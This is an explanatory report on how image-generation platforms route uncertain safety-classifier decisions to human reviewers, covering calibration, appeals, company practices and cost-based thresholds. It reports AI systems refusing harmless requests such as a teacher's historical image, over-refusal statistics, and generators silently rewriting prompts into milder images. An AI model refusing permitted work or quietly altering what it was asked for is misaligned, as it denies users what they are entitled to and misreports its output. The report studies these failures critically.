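# Human review of uncertain decisions in AI image-generation safety systems

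## What happens when a safety classifier is unsure about an image request?

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt, or edits a picture that the user uploads. The companies behind these services forbid certain images and enforce their rules largely with safety classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a prompt, an uploaded picture or a generated image breaks the rules. The estimate is often clear-cut, but when it is uncertain, the platform must either let software decide or pass the case to a trained person, which moderators call escalation.

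Developers of image generators have published little about what their systems do when a classifier is unsure. They mostly document automatic refusals, with people reviewing some of the activity afterwards. There is no public record of a generator holding ordinary doubtful requests for a person to review before it responds. Most studies of when to involve a human reviewer concern posts and comments on social platforms. That task is somewhat different because a post already exists, while a generator can still refuse to make the image.

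Suppose a history teacher asks an image generator for a picture of a wounded soldier in a field hospital, and the violence classifier scores her request 0.20.

### Three checkpoints

The system can check the teacher's request at three points. It can screen her prompt and any picture she uploads, such as an old photograph she wants in colour, before it generates anything. It can also screen the finished image before she sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes all three checks in a live product. A language model first checks the request against policy. A safety model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content rules and the intent of prompts, then examines all text and pictures going into the generator and the image coming out. All of these checks block automatically. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a successor, Images 2.6.

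Checking the prompt takes little computation because the system has not yet started generating an image. *InGuard* (2026), a research design, reduces the work further by reusing the numerical encoding of the prompt that the image model needs anyway. Its classifier sorts that encoding into levels of pornographic and gory content, and the system blocks the prompt if either level reaches a set limit. But the same prompt can produce very different images. "Wounded soldier" may produce a man with a bandaged arm or one with an open abdomen, and only a check on the finished image can establish which.

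The uploaded picture needs its own check because the instruction that comes with it may be neutral. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, paired 660 pictures with nine instructions each and sent each pair to four editing systems. Google's Gemini refused 87.1% of instructions with a harmful purpose, and OpenAI's GPT Image refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve the quality, the refusal rates dropped to 24.2% and 22.4%. The two systems also blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of benign edits. Wording seems to have mattered a great deal. GPT Image refused one harmful instruction every time and allowed another a third of the time, although a moderation model had given the two texts identical scores.

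These were 2025 models, and OpenAI's newer system analyses pictures and prompts together. Yang and colleagues also concede that it is debatable whether a neutral edit of an unsafe picture should be refused. For example, a teacher might brighten a photograph of a casualty station.

### What a score of 0.20 means

A score is the number a classifier gives a case, usually between 0 and 1. A threshold is the score at which the system changes what it does. Suppose the platform allows everything below 0.10 and refuses everything from 0.60 upwards. The range between those thresholds is the review band, and a person reviews any case that scores within it, including the teacher's request.

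The score is useful for this purpose only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of requests scored at 0.20 break the rules. Of 1,000 requests with that score, which the teacher's request also received, roughly 200 would break the rules and 800 would not. Refusing them all would produce about 800 false positives (permitted requests treated as violations), while allowing them all would produce about 200 false negatives (violations let through). The case for a review band is that a reviewer who could reliably separate the two groups would avoid both kinds of error.

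Two further measures describe how well a system does across its traffic. Recall is the share of rule-breaking cases that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that really break the rules. Imagine 10,000 requests of which 100 are violations. A system that flags 160 requests, 80 of them correctly, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%. Lower the threshold until it flags 400 and catches 95 violations, and recall rises to 95% while precision falls to about 24%. (A system that flagged nothing would still be right about 9,900 of the 10,000, so overall accuracy tells one very little here.)

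Claims of calibration are hard to verify, and companies do not always define the term in the same way. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the scores of the company's text-and-image classifier as the likelihood that content matches a category. OpenAI's forum notice, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, describes them as the probability that content violates the relevant policies. The difference is large for the teacher. OpenAI's moderation guide for developers defines the violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and a wounded soldier matches that definition whether or not a platform permits the picture. The guide's own example, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8. A platform that read such a category score as the probability of a rule violation would probably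 refuse her outright. Her score of 0.20 therefore has to estimate the probability that her request breaks the platform's rules, which depends on more than whether the picture shows an injury.

Published tests of the same classifier don't establish how well it performs on images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.875 for violence on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. That figure covers only text, and the document gives no equivalent for images.

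In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) independently audited a low-cost commercial decision model on 142,658 comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Where the model gave a probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of the human raters had called the comment toxic. The audit covered a single product and only text moderation, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a violence classifier for images. It does suggest that a platform should test its scores against human labels before using them to set a review band.

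### Allow, refuse, alter or escalate

Once the system has a score, it has four options. It can allow the teacher's request, but if the request belongs to the bad 20%, someone receives an image that the rules forbid. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives an idea of how often that happens with prompts that the company wrote specifically to produce violations. The more precise of its two models made a safe image in 77.0% of cases, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with an unsafe image that would have reached the user. OpenAI points out that ordinary traffic differs considerably from this test set. The card has no matching figure for permitted requests that the system refused.

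Refusal puts the burden on people like the teacher. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One prompt asked for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, which two of the generators refused and two accepted. Models that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). Those models are now old, but the same tension appears within a single product. OpenAI (2025) tested its GPT-4o image generator on adversarial conversations with and without an extra layer of refusals by the chat model. The extra layer raised the score for avoiding forbidden output from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for not refusing permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856.

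The filter's strictness depends partly on product settings. Developers who use OpenAI's image models can choose between default filtering and a less restrictive setting, so one application may block an image that another allows.

A system can also rewrite a request it is unsure about, but the resulting image may not be what the user wanted. *SPOT* (2026) instructs a language model to find and replace the smallest risky parts of a prompt, and requires the final prompt to describe a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children. A teacher who asked for a picture of a wartime field hospital would get one she couldn't use. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting prompts to reduce unnecessary refusals and found that it often changed what the user had meant. A platform that rewrites prompts without telling users may not learn that it has failed, because its logs will record a successful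 generation.

The remaining option is to escalate the case to a human reviewer. An escalated case usually comes with a reason code, a fixed label that records why it was sent on, so that the reviewer knows what to look for. Before involving a person, the platform can try second-model review, in which another AI model, usually slower and more capable, checks the case.

Reviewers' time is limited, so someone has to decide which cases they see. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a paper on toxic comments, compared sending moderators the highest-scoring cases with sending them the cases the model was least certain about. The uncertainty-based strategy treated false positives and false negatives more evenly. If reviewers worked strictly from the highest score down, they would reach the teacher's request, at 0.20, only after every case at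 0.9, including many that hardly need a human opinion.

### Doubt about the picture and doubt about the rules

A middling score can arise in two ways. The software may be unable to establish what the picture shows, such as whether a dark patch on a soldier's tunic is mud or blood. A sharper image, a better model or a second look can resolve that. Alternatively, the picture may be clear but the policy unclear. For example, the soldier has plainly lost a leg, and the written policy permits educational material, forbids gore, and leaves open which rule takes precedence. Looking more closely at the picture doesn't help in that case, so someone with the authority to interpret the policy has to decide, and ideally records the decision for future cases.

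For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people independently labeled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Three automatic classifiers then matched the agreed labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. The differences between the classifiers must come from the software, since the images and labels were the same for all three. The disagreement between the two people is harder to explain, but some of it may well come from ambiguity in the meaning of "unsafe".

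*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows doubt about the rules more clearly. The study gave AI models that process pictures and text the social network Bluesky's moderation policy and examined where their decisions differed. When one model labelled something sexual and the other pornographic, human annotators agreed on which decision was better in 89% of cases. They agreed in only 40% of cases when the models were split between rude and safe.

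Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to detect such cases automatically. They ran five copies of one language model on 1,000 items of possible hate speech, giving each copy a different outlook, such as a focus on harm or on free expression. When the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, the detection signal correlated more strongly with disagreement among human annotators (0.52) than it did across the whole sample (0.41). They interpret this to mean that a better model cannot remove this uncertainty and that somebody has to specify which values come first. The correlation is moderate, and they caution that it doesn't establish why people disagreed.

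The score alone doesn't show which kind of doubt is present. In Yadav's audit, the model's confidence had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04). Asking the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and measuring how undecided those answers were raised the correlation to 0.60. This method helped general-purpose models but not specialist ones. For the teacher's picture, similar questions might be whether blood is visible, whether the man is dying and whether the setting is medical. A reviewer would find those answers much more useful than a score of 0.20 alone.

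### Where a person can enter

Inline review happens before the user gets an answer. It is the only form that can prevent both errors, because the reviewer can release the teacher's picture or stop someone else's before anybody has seen it, but it is also the hardest to provide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools, and the new version cut generation time by up to half. If one image in a thousand went to a person for one minute, reviewers would face 3 million cases and 50,000 hours of work every week. That would take 1,250 people, each reviewing for 40 hours a week without breaks. Any shortfall would create a backlog of waiting cases, including that of the teacher, who expected a picture within seconds. Transloadit, a company that sells file-processing software, advises platforms to consider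 reviewer capacity when choosing thresholds, since a wider review band means a longer queue.

A person can also review a decision after an appeal, as when the teacher objects to the system's refusal. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that overturn the original decision. An appeal can correct a false positive, though perhaps too late for the teacher's lesson. Appeals don't correct false negatives, because a user who asked for a forbidden image and got it has no reason to complain. Many people who were wrongly refused will also reword the prompt or give up instead of appealing, so appeals are a skewed sample of the system's mistakes, as Transloadit warns.

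Offline review takes place after the system has allowed or refused a request. The reviewer can't take back an image that the user has saved, but can look across many requests, notice that one account keeps probing for the same thing, and act against that account. OpenAI documents human reviewers in this role for suspected biological misuse, where they work alongside automated systems and the company suspends some accounts over continuing patterns. Offline review can also uncover false negatives if reviewers see a sample of what the system allowed, rather than only flagged activity.

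In all three arrangements, staff see material that users may have thought private. The teacher's prompt is innocuous, but other people upload family photographs or describe an illness. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends that developers identify each user with a scrambled code instead of a name or email address. This keeps the account holder's identity out of the request data, but not a face in an uploaded photograph or a name typed into the prompt. A reviewer needs enough of that material to judge the case fairly, and in a case like the teacher's, the picture's purpose may appear only in the surrounding conversation.

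## Which image platforms send doubtful cases to people, and when?

If an image generator refuses the history teacher's request for a picture of a wounded soldier, she will probably have to reword it or do without the picture. Human reviewers at these companies mostly decide whether to act against an account after the software has responded to a request. A few companies let users contest a refusal, sometimes only on a paid plan. Synthesia, which generates video, is the clearest example of a service that holds a request until a person approves it. No comparable hold for ordinary image requests has turned up in the published material of OpenAI, Microsoft, Stability AI, Midjourney, Civitai or Higgsfield.

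### What companies promise in their policies

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a broader outside comparison of the moderation policies of 14 American web tools that generate text, images or both, including ChatGPT, Midjourney, Adobe Firefly, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and xAI. Policies for seven of the tools described automated detection, and policies for five described human review. Some of the other nine tools may also have reviewers that their policies don't mention. The researchers collected the policies in late 2024, and their combined figures don't show what Google, Meta or xAI each do.

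Even a policy that mentions human review may commit the company to very little. Adobe told Firefly users that their prompts and results "may be reviewed through both automated (e.g., machine learning) and manual methods" (quoted by Gao and colleagues). This wording allows Adobe to show a user's prompt to an employee but doesn't require it to do so when a classifier is unsure. It also doesn't specify whether the review would take place while the user is still waiting for the image.

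Only five of the 14 tools clearly offered an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered only account restrictions, not decisions about individual images. Three tools invited feedback from people who thought a decision about their content was wrong. DreamStudio, a web tool from Stability AI, blurred images that its software flagged as inappropriate and suggested that unhappy users try a different prompt.

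### Holding a request for a person

Synthesia turns a written script into a video of a computer-generated presenter reading it. Suppose a teacher submits a script about surgery in wartime field hospitals. Diaz-Gomes writes in *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process* that automated systems assess content first and help identify what may need a closer look. If they flag her script, the video waits for a moderator. In *Why is my video taking a while to generate?*, Diaz-Gomes explains that the automatic check is instant but manual approval takes longer, and advises users to contact support if a video has been under manual review for more than 24 hours. This is inline review, because the teacher has no video until the moderator decides.

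Synthesia seems to have sent doubtful cases to people for years. In an older submission to Ofcom, the British media regulator, the company said it screened all content before releasing it to clients. It used software to handle the volume, but noted that judging context usually took a human moderator. *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, a case study from the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists grey-area cases among the difficulties the company faced in moderating at the point of creation.

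*Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) reports that Cinder, which sells moderation infrastructure, is supplying an AI agent that reviews every decision the moderation models make again, gathers context and escalates cases. In this report's terms, this is second-model review followed by escalation. The agent adds a layer of software between the first check and the moderator, so the number of videos that reach a person will depend heavily on how often it settles a case by itself.

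Human review of doubtful cases probably suits video better than still images. Users already expect to wait while a video renders, and the script contains much of what a moderator needs to judge. A five-word image prompt leaves most of the picture to the model, so a moderator would have to look at the finished image as well.

If a human moderator rejects the teacher's video, Synthesia treats the notification as a formal warning, according to its *Content Moderation Appeals*. She can appeal with an explanation and supporting documents, which staff review with the original video within 48 hours.

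At OpenAI, by contrast, software makes every decision before the user gets an answer. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes safety classifiers that screen the prompt. The Images 2.5 card, issued on 8 September, describes a language model that does this instead, along with a new combined analysis of the prompt and any uploaded picture. The newer safety model also considers the intent of a prompt, which could help the teacher, since the model may be less likely to refuse a request it recognises as part of a history lesson.

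Neither card describes a way to send uncertain cases to a person. For the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before generating an image, OpenAI trained the model to turn some harmful requests into safe ones, so users may receive a milder image than they requested. Some of these details may have changed with Images 2.6.

### Contesting a refusal

D-ID, which animates portraits that users upload, offers some customers manual review of blocked images. Its moderation system, which another company supplies, may block an image of a recognisable person to prevent unauthorised or malicious use. A customer on the Advanced plan who has the rights to the image can then ask D-ID's legal team to review it. Human review makes sense here because software may recognise the face but can't determine from the picture whether the customer has permission to use it, while a lawyer can ask to see the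 licence.

Enterprise customers can override the restrictions "in certain cases", which D-ID doesn't specify. For sexual, violent or offensive material, the company mentions only automatic blocking. If the teacher were an Advanced customer and her soldier were a well-known general whose portrait she had licensed, she could ask for a review. But if the software blocked the picture because the general was bleeding, D-ID describes no way to request one.

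Higgsfield's staff can refund a confirmed false positive, but they can't reverse the classifier's decision. The company offers image and video models from several outside providers, and either its own filters or the provider's can block a request. Higgsfield's *Why was my content flagged as NSFW* (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual or otherwise explicit content) lists medical imagery, swimwear and ambiguous wording among the common causes of false positives. Higgsfield automatically returns the credits for blocked generations on almost all of its models. A user who doesn't get them back can send support the time of the request, the model and the prompt.

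Part of the reason is that Higgsfield has no access to the outside providers' internal moderation rules, but the help page doesn't explain why its staff can't overrule the company's own filters. Higgsfield advises users to rephrase the prompt, change the reference picture or try another model. Kaiber also offers several models, and its *Why was my generation blocked due to content moderation* notes that a request that fails in one may work in another. Kaiber returns credits for failed generations and refers puzzled users to support. Switching models may get the teacher her picture, but the provider that refused her probably never learns that it made a mistake.

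According to its integrity report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI informs users of enforcement decisions in writing and lets them appeal. The measures the company describes against users include warnings and disabled accounts, so users can probably appeal action on an account. It is unclear whether a single refused prompt also counts as an enforcement decision that they can appeal, and DreamStudio's advice to try another prompt dates from the same period.

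OpenAI's documented appeal process concerns accounts. According to its *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, people who appeal should give their user and organisation numbers, any relevant context about their usage and, if they suspect that someone else got into the account, the dates of that access. The form suits a customer who has lost access, but it does not fit a teacher who has a working account and one refused picture.

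User complaints give some idea of how appeals work in practice. Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums devoted to six image-generation tools, kept 1,123 posts about moderation, and analysed a random 130 of them with their comments. Users of five of the six tools complained that software had blocked harmless requests, including historical and educational ones. Complaints about appeals concerned three tools. One person described waiting five months to recover an OpenAI account after moderation of images made with DALL-E, the company's earlier image model. A Midjourney user who appealed received a message that the "AI moderator" still thought the prompt was probably against the rules, so software seems to have answered the appeal.

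These posts show that an appeal button doesn't guarantee a human decision, or a timely one. They can't be used to estimate how often appeals fail, because people are more likely to post about a bad experience than an uneventful one.

To reduce the number of cases that need an appeal, the researchers also recommend "soft moderation" where possible, such as a warning instead of a block, according to the University of Chicago. A generator could warn the teacher that her picture may show injuries and let her confirm that she wants it. This would take no reviewer time, but a user with bad intentions could confirm too.

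Social networks offer image generators little guidance here, though they have moderated posts for much longer. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms, found that only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing the moderation of AI-generated content, and neither explained how it handled such content specifically. If the teacher eventually got her picture and a social network removed it, she would generally have to appeal as she would for any other post.

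### Review after the answer

Stability AI gives the fullest description of routine human review at an image generator. Its filters block prompts and uploads automatically. In-house and external moderators then review flagged prompts and images, along with some of the content that the software did not flag. Stability AI doesn't say how much unflagged content they review or how it selects that content. A small random sample would turn up few missed violations if violations are rare.

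The moderators can warn a user or disable an account. But many people reach Stability AI's models through another company's app, and then the moderators contact that company, which can attach an identifier to each request to trace misuse to a particular person. Stability AI doesn't describe any way for a moderator to send a user a picture that a filter wrongly refused. A reviewer who saw the teacher's blocked prompt the next day might decide it was harmless, but the teacher would not necessarily hear about it.

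OpenAI's two cards mention human reviewers only for suspected biological misuse. While preparing Images 2.0, the company asked a bioweapons expert to assess test pictures such as infographics, and the expert judged a few accurate enough to potentially help a novice with a harmful task. In response, OpenAI wrote a biological-risk policy specifically for images. Software enforces the policy live, and afterwards human reviewers and AI models with strong biological knowledge look for misuse together. OpenAI also reports expanding its offline monitoring more generally, but doesn't say whether people help monitor for violence or sexual content. The cards therefore don't document any point at which a person at OpenAI would look at the teacher's soldier.

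Midjourney relies partly on moderators from its community. According to its *Community Guidelines*, the company automatically blocks some text and image inputs, but an input that gets through isn't necessarily allowed. Moderators can warn users who break the rules, give them a time-out or block them, so a user can be warned about a request even after the software has generated an image for it.

niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?* covers a related service for anime-style pictures. An "AI Moderator" there rejects prompts, including any with terms that might imply gore, and the company reassures users that a rejection is not a ban. It refers users of its mobile app who receive certain rejection messages to a support channel on the chat service Discord. Someone there can presumably help the teacher to find wording that the software accepts, which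 is useful to her but is some way short of a fresh decision on her original prompt.

Members of Civitai, a site where people generate and share images, help check images' content ratings by playing a game called Knights of New Order. The game launched in May 2025, according to *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a post attributed to the company. The company reports millions of ratings a month and uses them to correct individual mistakes and improve its systems.

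Paying moderators to review that volume would be very expensive. But the members aren't trained staff, and they judge pictures that already exist, so the game doesn't help someone whose prompt the software has refused. Civitai argues that borderline cases may need human review, but *From Regex to Real-Time* does not explain whether the images hardest for Civitai's classifiers go to members first, or what happens when members disagree. The method also depends on pictures that strangers may see, so it would be poorly suited to a family photograph uploaded for private editing.

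### Microsoft's confidence threshold

The closest published match to escalation on low confidence comes from Microsoft. The company sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, including image generation, through its cloud service Azure. Suppose a firm that makes school software has built the teacher's image tool on Azure. Filters check her prompt and the resulting picture in real time, with severity thresholds that the firm can adjust. Separately, Microsoft monitors the firm's use of the service for abuse, in this order:

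1. Classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and outputs and assign it a severity level.
2. Other software looks for patterns in the firm's usage. It considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as when someone repeatedly tries to trick the model into ignoring its rules.
3. An AI model reviews a sample of the flagged material to check whether the earlier software was right.
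4. If this automated review doesn't reach the required confidence in a complex case, or if it is unavailable, an authorised Microsoft employee may examine the material and confirm or correct the result.

The confidence threshold applies to the AI reviewer in the third step, so the teacher's original score of 0.20 wouldn't be enough to bring in a person. The software would first have to flag her request or connect it with a suspicious pattern. Microsoft would then have to include it in the sample, and the AI reviewer would have to be unsure about it. Even then, Microsoft says only that human review "may be introduced". It doesn't publish the threshold or how many cases fall below it.

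The employee is also judging whether the school-software firm, or somebody using its product, is abusing Microsoft's service, not whether the teacher should get her picture. If Microsoft confirms a problem, it emails the firm, which normally gets a chance to explain or fix the cause before losing access. Microsoft can suspend access without that chance if the abuse is severe or repeated. The teacher received her picture or refusal long before this review, and the employee's correction doesn't change it.

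The order is fairly recent but appears stable. Microsoft added AI review to its data-privacy documentation in November 2024. In October 2025 it extended that documentation from Azure OpenAI to a wider group of models called Azure Direct Models. Microsoft left the confidence clause essentially unchanged when it added the new name to its abuse-monitoring text.

Microsoft's reviewers can access only material that the system has flagged or linked to a potentially abusive pattern, and they need a manager's approval and a secure workstation to retrieve it. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers located there.

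Some Microsoft customers can apply to switch off human review. Under "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft doesn't store prompts and outputs for human review, and its employees don't read them. This option is for firms that handle highly confidential material or don't believe they have the right to let Microsoft's staff see it. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

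AI review can continue for customers who have turned off human review. If it detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. The company acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. Accuracy could fall most for the customers who have good reason to apply to turn off human review. For example, a firm that produces surgical illustrations would want to protect patients' privacy, but Higgsfield lists such images as a common source of false positives. When the AI reviewer is uncertain about one of them, it cannot send the case to a person.

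The table compares what each company has documented. D-ID and Synthesia make video, but both offer a form of human review that image generators could copy.

| Platform | Inline review | Appeal | Offline review | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 and 2.5 | Software only | For action against accounts | Human reviewers for suspected biological misuse | Whether people review other kinds of content |
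| Microsoft, Azure | Software only | Customers can usually explain or fix a problem | AI review, then possibly an employee if confidence is low | The confidence threshold and the number of cases below it |
| Stability AI | Software only | For enforcement decisions | Moderators see flagged content and some unflagged content | Whether one refused prompt is open to appeal; size of the unflagged sample |
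| Midjourney | Software only | One user reported an automated reply | Community moderators warn or block users | Whether a classifier's doubt brings in a moderator |
| Civitai, in *From Regex to Real-Time* | No human hold described | None described | Members rate existing images | How the site selects images and settles disagreements |
| Higgsfield | Software only | Refund possible, but no reversal | None described | Why staff can't overrule the company's own filters |
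| D-ID, animated portraits | Software only | Legal team reviews some blocked pictures for Advanced customers | None described | Which cases Enterprise customers can override |
| Synthesia, video | A moderator approves some videos before release | Reviewed within 48 hours | None described | The score or rule that triggers a hold |

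## How are the thresholds for human review set?

A platform can set its thresholds by comparing the likely losses from allowing a request, refusing it, or sending it to a human reviewer. Human review makes sense at the scores where it has the smallest likely loss. No company appears to have published the scores at which its image generator sends requests to reviewers. The theory is much older than image generators, and the nearest practical evidence comes from the settings that Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish for developers.

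### Allow, refuse or review

The method comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to a machine's errors, correct readings and rejections (characters it declined to read), and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when to reject. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model of a classifier that can abstain.

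To apply the model to an image generator, let p be the probability that a request breaks the rules. Let C_FN be the cost of allowing a violation, C_FP the cost of refusing a permitted request, and c_R the cost of one review. Assume for the moment that reviewers never make mistakes. The average costs are then:

- allowing the request: p × C_FN
- refusing it: (1 − p) × C_FP
- reviewing it: c_R, whatever p is

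Reviewing has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above c_R/C_FN, and than refusing when p is below 1 − c_R/C_FP. These two values are the thresholds, and the review band lies between them.

Suppose the platform scores a missed violation as 100, a wrong refusal as 5 and a human review as 1, with higher scores for worse outcomes. It only has to decide how bad each outcome is compared with the others, because multiplying all three scores by ten wouldn't change the thresholds.

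Without reviewers, the platform should refuse requests that score above 5/105, or about 0.048, where allowing and refusing have the same expected loss. The history teacher's request for an image of a wounded soldier scored 0.20. The expected loss is 20 if the platform allows it and 4 if it refuses, so without reviewers it would refuse, even though there is an 80% chance that her request is fine. With perfect reviewers, requests that score between 0.01 and 0.80 should go to review. A review adds a loss of only 1, so her request goes to a person.

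Allowing and refusing a request have equal expected harm at a score of 0.048, because a missed violation is treated here as twenty times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the two errors were equally bad, that score would be 0.5 and the review band would be centred there. A platform that sent reviewers only the cases scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, where the classifier is most undecided, would never show them the teacher's request.

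Chow's 1970 paper also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases the system leaves undecided at each threshold. A platform with accurate scores can therefore predict the benefit of a wider review band before hiring more reviewers. For example, if lowering the bottom threshold sends 1,000 more requests scoring about 0.02 to human review, reviewers who make no mistakes should catch about 20 violations that the platform would otherwise have allowed.

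### When reviewers make mistakes or are scarce

Now suppose that reviewers miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 5% of permitted requests. (These are invented figures, like the costs.) A review then costs c_R plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes:

c_R + (0.10 × p × 100) + (0.05 × (1 − p) × 5)

When c_R is 1, this comes to 1.25 + 9.75p, and the band shrinks to between about 0.014 and 0.25. Reviewing the teacher's request now costs 3.20, still less than the 4 for refusing it.

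The review band shrinks almost entirely at the top. For a request that scores 0.50, refusal has an expected loss of 2.50 and lets no violation through. Sending it to a reviewer who misses one violation in ten has an expected loss of 5 from those misses alone, so refusing is better. At the bottom of the band, the alternative to review is to allow everything. A reviewer who catches 90% of violations is still much better than that, so the lower threshold hardly moves.

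Now suppose there are too few reviewers. Time spent on the teacher's picture can't be spent on other cases, and that time is now worth more, so c_R rises to 3. The cost of review has risen relative to both allowing and refusing, so both thresholds move inwards, to about 0.036 and 0.12. Reviewing the teacher's request would cost 5.20, and the platform refuses her again.

| Reviewers | Cost of a review (c_R) | Review band | Expected cost of reviewing the teacher's request | Cheapest choice for her |
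|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.01 to 0.80 | 1.00 | Review |
| Make mistakes | 1 | 0.014 to 0.25 | 3.20 | Review |
| Perfect | 3 | 0.03 to 0.40 | 3.00 | Review |
| Make mistakes | 3 | 0.036 to 0.12 | 5.20 | Refuse (4.00) |

Neither the reviewers' errors nor the cost of review would on its own keep her request from being reviewed. Perfect reviewers would be worth using at a cost of 3, and the fallible ones at any cost below 1.80. A platform that wants to review more requests like hers could therefore train its reviewers better or hire more of them.

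All of this assumes inline review. The saving from offline review is smaller and harder to estimate, so a platform shouldn't use the same band for both.

### Who decides what an error costs?

The costs are guesses, because nobody can measure what it is worth to a teacher to get her picture, or how much a gory image harms the person who sees it. These guesses matter a great deal. If the platform counts a wrong refusal as 20 instead of 5 and leaves the other numbers in the last row of the table unchanged, the band becomes roughly 0.044 to 0.55. Refusing the teacher would then cost 16 and reviewing her request 5.80, so her request would go to a reviewer after all.

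The company pays its reviewers, but the teacher bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, and a victim of a forbidden image may not be a customer at all. A company that counts only its own expenses will probably set C_FP too low and refuse too much. Even if the numbers are wrong, writing them down lets a colleague or a regulator see which assumption led to the refusal and challenge it.

A platform also needs different thresholds for different categories, because a missed violation does more damage in some than in others. Suppose the platform assigns a loss of 10 to wrongly allowing a slightly too revealing swimwear picture and still assigns 5 to a wrong refusal, and reviewers make the same mistakes as before. With a loss of 1 per review, the band for swimwear is about 0.14 to 0.65, much higher than the band for gore.

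When a review costs 3, the swimwear band disappears because review is never the lowest-cost choice. The platform does best to allow everything below about 0.33 and refuse everything above it. If it used the gore thresholds for swimwear too, it would use scarce reviewers on pictures that software could handle at lower cost.

### Checking that a score is a probability

The thresholds are probabilities, so the method works only if the scores are accurate probabilities too. Suppose that only 5% of requests scoring 0.20 break the rules. If reviewers are fallible and each review costs 3, the platform would treat the score as a 20% chance of a violation and refuse these requests. For every 1,000 of them, it would refuse 950 permitted ones, at a cost of 4,750, while reviewing all 1,000 would have cost about 3,740.

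*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate reject threshold for each class. This could help a platform whose classifier overestimates the probability of gore and underestimates that of nudity, but the platform would need labelled cases to find the thresholds.

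The platform also needs such cases to check calibration. It can take a random sample of requests with scores near 0.20, have trained people label them without seeing the score, and count the violations. If 50 in 1,000 break the rules, the platform should treat a score of 0.20 as about a 0.05 probability of a violation.

The sample has to be fairly large. Five violations in 100 labelled requests would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, which covers most of the band from 0.036 to 0.12. With 50 in 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. The lower threshold is the hardest to check, because 1,000 requests with a true rate of 0.014 contain only about 14 violations. The sample must also include requests that the platform allowed, or the lower end of the scale goes unchecked. The platform needs to repeat the check when it changes the classifier, and may need to repeat it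 if users start asking for different things.

Where the policy is unclear, as with the soldier who has lost a leg, the platform has to decide on a rule before it can calculate a threshold or a reviewer's error rate for such pictures, because more labels won't make the policy clearer.

### Severity is a different measurement

Some vendors grade how harmful a picture is, which is different from how likely it is to break a rule. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* defines probability as the model's confidence that content belongs in a harm category, and severity as the amount of harm if it does. Its example of low probability with high severity is a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence.

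In the cost calculation, p represents confidence that a picture breaks the rules, and C_FN, the cost of wrongly allowing it, reflects severity. Suppose one picture has a 2% chance of being extreme gore, with a C_FN of 500, and another has a 50% chance of being a minor violation, with a C_FN of 10. The expected cost of allowing the first is 10, compared with 5 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Ranking by probability alone would put the second picture first.

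Google's *Safety settings* says that the Gemini API, through which developers use Google's models, blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe and ignores its severity. The page warns that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may find the second sentence worse.

Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers text models on the company's business platform, describes a default method that blocks content if either its probability or its severity rating reaches the chosen level. Under the strictest setting, content that is very unlikely to break a rule could be blocked for its severity alone. On a literal reading, that setting would block the content in the page's sample response, which is rated negligible in probability and low in severity for hate speech. Unlike the cost calculation, neither method weighs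 a small chance of serious harm against a large chance of minor harm.

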